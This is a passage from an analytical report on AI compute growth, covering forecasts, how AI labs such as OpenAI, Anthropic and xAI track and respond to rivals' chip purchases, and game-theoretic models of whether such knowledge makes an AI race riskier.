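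METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments could have grown faster than compute for training. But METR saw internal figures, while Tadepalli infers the extra compute partly from Anthropic's incentives. If Tadepalli is right, chip purchases are still quite useful for forecasting, since AI help and compute growth go together.

A different explanation doesn't require AI to have helped much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar change in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the pattern in public scores well, and METR thinks that other causes mattered in late 2025. It would be harder to defend if Anthropic's progress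 kept accelerating through 2027.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also tested AI's help directly. Participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models speed up some research work, but the pilot covered only one task. A lab can't necessarily finish its whole research program 1.8 times as fast, since many experiments still have to wait for chips.

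The distinction between AI help and compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI rather than more compute. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

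### How did earlier forecasts do?

Forecasts of compute have been more accurate than forecasts of AI's abilities. AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI automates AI research during 2027, came out in April 2025 with a separate compute forecast. In that forecast, the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year, from around 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

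At that rate, the total would be about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and extrapolating from its figures gives roughly 42 million for late 2026. The projection is close to both figures, but it covers less than two years, and chip companies already had large orders during that period.

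Extrapolating the size of training runs worked less well. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models grew 4- to 5-fold a year. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, so even fourfold growth would have led to a run of about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest estimate for any model by then was 9.4 × 10^26, about a third of that. Labs had enough chips for larger runs but used much of their compute for other work, and their models still improved quickly.

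Whether AI 2027 was right about ability depends on the measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI 2027's time horizons at 80% reliability were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

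Naam also finds that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, a gap of about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the new pace. The gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real research depends on knowledge of a project and often has no clear end point. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a one-month time horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for a month. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong, because the benchmark and OpenAI's figure measure different work.

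Even forecasters who watched METR's trend closely have underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the previous leader. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative.

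By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to the original prediction. The February estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a single measurement was a poor reason to abandon the forecast. METR had also switched to harder tasks in between, which makes the final score hard to judge.

Predictions of how much AI would help with research have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is below METR's central estimate, though it overlaps with the lower end of METR's range.

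### Labs can outgrow the chip supply only for a while

A lab's compute can keep growing faster than the world's total only if the lab takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calls the share that the leading labs don't yet use "headroom".

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share after t years is:

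20% × (4/3)^t

The two labs' share of the world's compute would reach 100% after 5.6 years. The date depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures for late 2026 suggest, their share would reach 100% after 3.7 years. All five leading labs together used about 38% at the end of 2025. If each lab's compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their combined share would reach 100% after 3.4 years. In practice the labs' growth would slow earlier, because other companies won't give up all their chips.

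Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the doubling time would lengthen from about six months to 7.6 months if growth fell from fourfold to threefold, and to 8.7 months if it fell to 2.6-fold. The change would be gradual, and better chips and methods would still bring progress.

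For labs to keep growing fourfold, the whole industry would have to grow faster. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper computation. This spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's output. That seems possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

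Compute can probably keep growing rapidly for another year or two. OpenAI had forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before. Because chips are also improving, its compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

### Money, power or chips?

Epoch AI argues that money is unlikely to run out first, using Anthropic as its example. Anthropic announced an expansion when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and investors later committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it. About $34.5 billion was to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and about $15.2 billion was to build five data centers.

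Separate companies borrowed the money and repay their lenders from the rent. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google has made similar promises for the data centers. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion for TPUs without Broadcom's backing, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

This shows that a fast-growing lab could borrow tens of billions of dollars in 2026, but it is weaker evidence that one could borrow hundreds of billions. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take roughly $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to offer the same protection. Lenders might reasonably doubt that a single supplier could pay if several labs had trouble repaying at once.

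The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Total investment could approach $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that must raise large sums before they can earn rental income. A shortage of money could well limit companies like these before it limits a lab backed by Google.

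Others expect electricity to be the limit. According to a Stanford course page, energy sets the pace because energy capacity grows 15% a year while chip production grows 45%. AI compute has been growing far faster than either, so 15% can't be the current limit. Data centers can take power from other uses or build their own supply, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Difficulty getting power still delays individual sites, such as OpenAI's planned New Mexico campus, and power should matter more as data centers take a larger share of the grid.

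Rental prices suggest that labs were limited more by the supply of working chips than by money in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and Google later agreed to pay SpaceX far more than the usual rates of 2025. If labs had been short of money, they would have rented less and prices should have fallen. We can't tell from rental prices whether the shortage began with chip production or with powered buildings to put the chips in, but memory and packaging had already limited production in 2025.

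## How do AI labs track their rivals' compute, and how do they respond?

AI labs learn about their rivals' compute from company filings, permits, shared suppliers and former employees. At least once, a competitor's staff photographed a data center from a plane. OpenAI's founders were already estimating Google's GPU count in 2017, so the labs clearly care how their compute compares. It is much harder to show that one lab buys chips because another has, since a lab with more customer demand than it can serve would buy as many as it could anyway when chips are in short supply.

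### OpenAI's early emails

The oldest evidence is a set of emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, though OpenAI published some of them to support its own side of the case.

In November 2015, shortly before OpenAI launched, Musk told its co-founder Greg Brockman to announce much more than $100 million in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Musk suggested $1 billion. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

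The first known estimate of a rival's chips appears in a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) released. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs at the time, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a hardware cost of up to $12 million. That would still have been a twentieth of Google Brain's estimated total.

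Sutskever had worked at Google, and the email includes details that seem to have come from people inside the company, such as how Google Brain's jobs used up DeepMind's computing quotas. The 100,000 figure was still an estimate.

The email also proposed that OpenAI go well beyond catching up and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. But Sutskever also wanted more chips for OpenAI's own projects. A month earlier, he had told Musk that these projects, such as a program to play the video game Dota 2, needed ten times as many GPUs within two months.

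By January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He based this on a chart of research papers rather than a count of chips, but the discussion soon turned to money and compute. That December, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". That month, Sam Altman told him about a planned deal to move OpenAI's rented computing from Google, the company it most feared, to Microsoft.

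### The Colossus scare

On September 2, 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, online after 122 days of work. He called it the most powerful AI training system in the world and said it would double in size within months (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*).

xAI's site could be "online" without every chip working. Two people with direct knowledge of the company's chip order and the site's power capacity told The Information that they believed fewer than half of the chips were running, mainly because of limits on power or networking equipment. Semafor also doubted that the site had enough power.

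The power figures make the doubts believable. 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts before cooling, at roughly 1,450 watts each. Semafor reported that Musk had installed 20 gas turbines that could power 50,000 homes, or roughly 63 megawatts. That would run about 31,000 to 44,000 H100s, depending on how much power went to cooling. The site could also draw on the local grid, so this doesn't prove that Musk exaggerated. Epoch AI's records list Colossus at 100,000 H100s from that September, so if the sources were right, the shortfall probably didn't last long.

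Rivals took the announcement seriously anyway. Altman told some Microsoft executives that xAI could soon have access to more computing power than OpenAI, according to someone who heard the remarks. Reid Hoffman, who helped found OpenAI, said publicly that Musk was still catching up.

Hoffman was closer to the truth. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had about 384,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024, far more than xAI had in Memphis. Altman's reported worry was therefore wrong if it was about total compute, though Colossus may well have been the largest single cluster.

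A propeller plane later made several passes over the site while its passengers photographed and filmed it. The Information based its account on photos and on one person with direct knowledge of the flight. The passengers worked for a "data center competitor" that The Information did not name. They noted the gas turbines and looked for signs of how xAI cooled its servers. In a newsletter for The Information, the same reporter listed the flight among the tactics of "OpenAI and other artificial intelligence developers", but the original account does not say that OpenAI's employees were on board.

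The passengers could use the turbines and cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site could use, and perhaps to work out how xAI had built it so quickly. They could not tell from this equipment how many of the chips inside were running, which was the main point in dispute.

### OpenAI turns to Oracle

In late 2024, OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company would look beyond Microsoft for compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*, which relays The Information's unnamed sources, Altman feared that Microsoft couldn't deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI. Altman asked Microsoft to speed up a data center in Wisconsin, and OpenAI negotiated with Oracle to lease a whole site in Abilene, Texas.

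Colossus could have made OpenAI want the whole Abilene site, or want it sooner, but it can't explain why OpenAI first went to Oracle. OpenAI had announced its first Oracle deal in June, about three months before Musk's announcement, and had been planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate with Microsoft since 2023.

xAI also affected the deal in another way. Oracle and the developer Crusoe had first discussed designing the Abilene site for xAI. When Musk decided to build alone, Altman "pounced", according to three people who worked on the deal, whom Siegler, in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, cites from The Information. OpenAI got the site because a rival gave it up.

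The response was also slow. Abilene reached a gigawatt of facility power around November 2026, two years after the lease talks, and by then xAI had built a second, much larger data center in Memphis. A lab that orders a data center in response to a rival's announcement therefore has to guess what the rival will have years later.

### "Compute is the ballgame"

On April 8, 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that it went to some of OpenAI's investors after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos. Both companies were considering stock market listings. Key Context reviewed the memo, which compared the two companies' capacity:

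| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | not reported | "low double-digit" GW | 30 GW |
| Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI | 1.4 GW | 3 to 4 GW | 7 to 8 GW | not reported |

OpenAI wrote that its lead was "widening" even at the high end of its forecast for Anthropic. The widening is clearer in gigawatts than in growth rates. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, Anthropic's capacity would grow only slightly more slowly than OpenAI's, going from 74% of OpenAI's capacity to about 62%.

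OpenAI's own plan to reach 30 gigawatts was also far from certain. The company said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity, and an unnamed source told Key Context that OpenAI could see a way to another 14. That leaves about 8 gigawatts unaccounted for.

In the memo, OpenAI mainly argued that compute had become "a product constraint". It said more compute would let it train better models and serve more people, and the revenue would pay for more compute. Quartz reports that OpenAI also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a capacity shortage might explain why Anthropic released Mythos only to a few partner companies. Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit the release.

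Key Context agreed with OpenAI, and its writer complained that Claude often went down because of high demand. Asked for comment, Anthropic pointed reporters to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new deal with Google and Broadcom for roughly 3.5 gigawatts of compute starting in 2027.

OpenAI had a good reason to want investors to think about compute that week, because Anthropic was winning business customers with less of it. According to Quartz, Anthropic's share of US companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

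### Why Anthropic had bought less

The memo was partly a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, he said some companies were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks) and "pull the risk dial too far". On a podcast in February 2026, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some other companies, and suggested that some of them had not "written down the spreadsheet".

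Amodei's concern was financial, because a lab has to commit to compute long before it knows how much its customers will want. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $17.0 billion in revenue. If revenue had stayed at the previous quarter's $11.6 billion, the same spending would have equaled 85% of it.

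OpenAI argued that Amodei's caution now looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". That argument has some support, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April, and the company had to ration access to Claude. If Anthropic paid three times its long-term prices for its $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, roughly the premium that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, buying late cost it about $3.3 billion extra in that quarter alone.

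That is a large sum, but it doesn't show that Amodei made a bad decision in 2025. Hardly anyone could have counted on revenue more than tripling in about three months. If revenue had grown much more slowly, Anthropic would have been glad not to owe the money.

### What Anthropic bought next

Within a month of the memo, Anthropic had agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. Anthropic listed both agreements in May when it announced a deal to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, adding more than 300 megawatts. It signed further agreements with SpaceX through October.

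Nobody has published Anthropic's capacity for late 2026, so checking the memo's forecast requires an estimate. Adding the Amazon and Colossus 1 capacity to the memo's 1.4 gigawatts gives about 2.7 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, estimates that the SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. At the roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google seems to be paying, this would rent about 940,000 H100e, or roughly 0.8 gigawatts. That figure includes Colossus 1, which is already counted in the 2.7, so the total would be about 3.2 gigawatts, before counting any other new capacity from Google, Microsoft or CoreWeave.

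The forecast of 3 to 4 gigawatts for the end of 2026 therefore still looks possible, though probably a little low. For outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts to be right, those other suppliers would have to provide about 2 gigawatts more.

Anthropic's future payments give a rough check on the memo's forecast for the next year. Cape Fear Advisors expects about $45.8 billion to fall due under Anthropic's longer-term agreements in the year to September 2027. In early 2026, a gigawatt cost Anthropic about $8.6 billion a year, if the memo's capacity figure is right, and cost OpenAI about $12.6 billion. At those prices, the money would pay for an average of 3.6 to 5.3 gigawatts. SpaceX would add perhaps 0.8, for a total of about 4.4 to 6.1. The memo's forecast implies a little over 4 gigawatts in the middle of that period, so this check also suggests that OpenAI guessed slightly low. Some of the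 payments may be for capacity that isn't running yet, which would bring the estimate closer to the forecast.

A forecast of a rival's compute can go out of date quickly when a third company has a finished data center to rent out, as SpaceX did.

### Renting Colossus 1 from a rival

Anthropic said it rented Colossus 1 to serve its customers. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled one of the main usage limits on its coding product for most paying subscribers. Amodei gave the same reason on stage, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

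Musk was an unlikely landlord for Anthropic, which he had said "hates Western civilization" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*). After spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he wrote that nobody had "set off my evil detector" and that leasing the site was acceptable because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

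Anthropic and everyone else learned from the lease that SpaceXAI could spare a site with about 45% of the compute it had used at the end of 2025. As the tenant, Anthropic also learns which chips the site actually has, how reliable they are and how quickly SpaceX can get more of them running.

By renting compute to Anthropic, SpaceX learns how much Anthropic needs, how urgently, and what it will pay. SpaceX might learn more if it can see how much power the chips draw. Chips that run at a steady load for weeks are probably training a model, while a load that follows the working day suggests the chips are serving users. The contract may limit what SpaceX can monitor or do with the information.

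Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) quotes Musk as saying the meetings with Anthropic's staff were about how the company makes sure Claude is good for humanity. There is no public evidence that Musk learned anything about Anthropic's research plans.

The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX disclosed in the filing for its own stock market listing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces, SpaceX also said it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2.

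The arrangement gives SpaceX and Anthropic some power over each other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that either company can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. SpaceX could take the chips back when it needs them, and Anthropic could leave when cheaper capacity becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because SpaceX seems to be the most expensive.

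### Where the information comes from

**Filings** are the most reliable source, because companies can be punished under securities law for false statements. One company's filing can also be checked against another's. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" had paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the same quarter without naming the supplier. Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, and the two figures are consistent with that. But companies only make these filings when they sell shares to the public, and the filings come out after the deals they describe.

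**Suppliers** know about purchases much earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic while building their own AI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. No public evidence shows that a cloud company has used such knowledge this way, or that OpenAI got its 1.4-gigawatt figure from a shared supplier. Smaller suppliers may reveal just as much. The sources who doubted Musk's claim about Colossus knew xAI's chip order, and Oracle and Crusoe worked on the same site for xAI and then for OpenAI.

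**Public records** reveal new sites. Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Buys Building for Third Supersized Data Center*, used property records and one person who knew about the project to report that xAI had bought a building for a third data center near Memphis. A lab doesn't need its own researchers to find such records, since The Information and SemiAnalysis both sell data on data centers.

**People** carry information when they change jobs, as Sutskever probably did, but it goes out of date quickly at current growth rates. If a lab quadruples its compute every year, a figure that was accurate when an employee left is half the true one six months later.

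Court cases produce unusually candid evidence, but often years late. The 2017 emails, for example, came out in 2024. Brockman's testimony about OpenAI's 2026 compute spending was a rare exception, because it gave rivals a figure for a year that had not ended.

Labs also publish figures about themselves when it helps them, but rivals can read those figures too. The April memo gave Anthropic three years of OpenAI's capacity figures and OpenAI's target for 2030.

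### Do labs buy because rivals buy?

Rivalry seems to influence chip purchases most at labs that are behind and have few customers. At labs with more customers than they can serve, demand explains most purchases. A lab may also expand because lenders or suppliers offer to fund it, as Broadcom did with up to $42 billion of potential financing for Anthropic, or reserve chips early because it fears there will be none left.

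These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict that labs will buy many chips at the same time. The best evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ, such as a lab that expands without customers or one that sees a rival expand and doesn't follow.

xAI is the clearest case of rivalry. While it was building Colossus, Musk wrote that being faster than any other AI company was "the only way to catch up". Grok was available only to paying subscribers of X at the time, so customer demand can't explain 100,000 H100s. Wayt found that xAI was still working out how to make money from Grok when it bought the third building. Musk may also have expected large models to pay off eventually, but said openly that the speed was about competitors.

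OpenAI in 2017 is a similar case, since it had almost nothing to sell and Sutskever judged its needs partly by what Google had. The Abilene lease is a more mixed case. Altman's reported fear of xAI points to rivalry, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told shareholders that Microsoft wasn't providing compute fast enough, which would have been a problem even without xAI.

Labs also compete on compute to impress researchers and investors. Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg offered "industry-leading levels of compute" when he recruited researchers for Meta's new lab in 2025. Musk's $1 billion figure in 2015 and OpenAI's memo in 2026 had a similar purpose. Both groups compare labs, so a rival's purchase can make a lab look weaker even if the lab has enough compute for its own work.

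Anthropic's behavior is the best evidence that labs don't simply match their rivals' spending on compute. In late 2025, Amodei knew that other labs were spending more and chose not to follow them. Anthropic expanded its compute much faster in 2026, after its revenue had more than tripled and its customers were running into usage limits. The memo can't have caused the first deal in that expansion, with Google and Broadcom, because Anthropic announced it earlier the same week. The later deals came after the memo, but they also came after the jump in demand, which had given Anthropic an obvious need for the chips.

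OpenAI also dropped an expansion at Abilene that a rival, Microsoft, took in March 2026, a month before the memo. According to Cleanview, problems with power and cooling equipment had taken the existing site offline for days at a time during the winter. OpenAI may have preferred other sites, but a lab that cared only about having more compute than its rivals would have been reluctant to let one of them take the space.

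SpaceX rented an entire data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX had wanted above all to stay ahead of Anthropic, it would have left the data center idle rather than rent it out.

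## Does knowing rivals' compute make the race more dangerous?

In formal models, knowing a rival's compute can make an AI race either safer or more dangerous. The danger rises when a small lead is enough to win and labs learn that they are almost level, because each then has more reason to cut corners on safety. It usually falls when they learn that one lab is far ahead, or that a feared rival is weaker than they thought. Compute estimates are too rough to show which lab is slightly ahead, so they probably reduce the danger more often than they increase it, but nobody seems to have tested this on real labs.

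### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

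A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions gains a team only one point, so if capabilities range up to 10, the more skilled team will usually still win.

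These are strong assumptions. There is a single winner, the losers' AI harms nobody, and teams can't buy more capability.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore holds back as long as:

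s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With e = 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.125, which leaves an 87.5% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75 and reduces that chance to 25%. If the leader with the 0.6 lead raised its safety level to 0.85, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.25. The follower would lower its safety level to do so, because winning would give it a payoff of almost 0.25, compared with 0.17 for waiting.

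### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which teams know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams both choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

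| Enmity (e) and maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when labs know nothing, but labs constantly test their own models, so that case hardly describes them. It is more useful to compare the last two columns, and either one can be safer.

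When teams know only their own capability, a team takes big risks only if it is weak, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ grows, it becomes unlikely that both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take big risks if their capabilities are close, which happens more often. But public information also lets a weak team that is well ahead take precautions it would otherwise have skipped. This benefit is larger when enmity is low, because a small lead is then enough to deter the follower.

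More competitors make close races more likely. With e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster under public information from 42% to 67%.

### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two competitors' scores, the first wins with probability:

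exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A competitor whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities become more dangerous at about m = 6. Below that, cutting corners adds so little to the chance of winning that even close rivals mostly don't do it, while weak competitors who can see how far behind they are stop taking the risk.

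The harm from public information in that example doesn't keep growing as m increases. If the best score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether or not capabilities are public.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require. American spending rose sharply, and the work became secret and less cautious. If AI development follows the same path, compute figures that are harmless to publish now could become harmful when labs think they are close to a specific goal.

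A wide gap doesn't always reduce the danger either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when countries deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. They found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this work also implies that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A country that finds losing unacceptable may deploy the unsafe technology even while it is behind.

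### Buying capacity to deter a rival

Labs can buy capability, and their purchases may change what rivals do. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established company might build more capacity than it needs so that it could flood the market if a competitor entered. In 1980 Avinash Dixit pointed out that this threat works only if the company would still want to carry it out after the competitor entered. Capacity can make the threat believable because the company can't recover the money it spent building that capacity.

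Suppose serving a batch of AI requests costs a lab $2 for chips and $1 for electricity. Before buying the chips, the lab wouldn't agree to serve the batch for less than $3. Once it owns chips that it can't resell, any price above $1 is better than leaving them idle. A rival that sees the chips should expect a price war in which it couldn't recover its own $3, so it may stay out. If the lab had only announced a plan to buy the chips, it would still face the full $3, and the rival would have little reason to expect the lab to charge less.

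AI chips fit Dixit's theory only partly, because their owners can rent them out. SpaceX rented a whole data center to Anthropic, and a company with that option has no need to start a price war. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft fit the theory better, because Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI's capacity target for 2030 is closer to an announcement than a commitment, since the company hadn't found sources for all of it.

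Deterrence also requires a market that one company could oversupply. In 2026, labs had more customers than they could serve, so one lab's new chips did little to reduce what another could earn. The theory would apply much better if labs had more capacity than their customers needed.

### When the same purchase provokes a rival

A rival's decision to speed up or give up depends largely on whether it thinks it can still catch up. This is the central assumption of the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). When a lab warns the public about a dangerous capability in its own AI system, the warning also suggests that the lab has made progress. The rival gains more from accelerating if the lab really is ahead, unless the lead is insurmountable, in which case the news discourages the rival.

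For example, suppose the benefit to the rival of accelerating is 3 if the lab has advanced and 1 if it hasn't, and the harm, including the added risk of an accident, is 2. The rival will accelerate if it thinks the lab is more than 50% likely to have advanced. If 70% of the labs that find such dangers are advanced, warnings will provoke the rival at least some of the time. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often than other labs.

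Chip purchases should have a similar effect, since a large order suggests that a lab has found something worth scaling up. But a lab may also order chips because it has many customers, so a large order is weaker evidence of research progress than a dangerous capability would be.

Some evidence suggests that real labs react this way. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows how fast a lab can redirect the researchers and chips it already has, but not that labs order more chips in response to news. Ding also says it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release plans.

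An experiment with human players also points toward matching. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players reacted to their opponent's last move. A company with lawyers and a board may not behave like people playing a simple game, but the result is a reason to doubt that labs will give up when they learn they have the least compute.

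*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to win may end up in a faster race. That seems plausible if the rival has the money and chips to respond, but a rival that can't get the chips may want to match a purchase and be unable to.

### How quickly do rivals find out?

Economists have studied a similar question in patent races, where only the first inventor gets the prize. In a 1983 paper, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed that if everyone sees every move immediately, a tiny head start can be enough to make a follower quit, because the leader can respond to any burst of effort. If moves are seen only after a delay, the follower has a reason to keep racing, because it has a chance to overtake before the leader notices. Faster information can therefore end a patent race early.

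Newer models of the race include a disaster that would hurt everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Both may therefore be willing to hold their speed to g, as long as each believes the other is doing the same.

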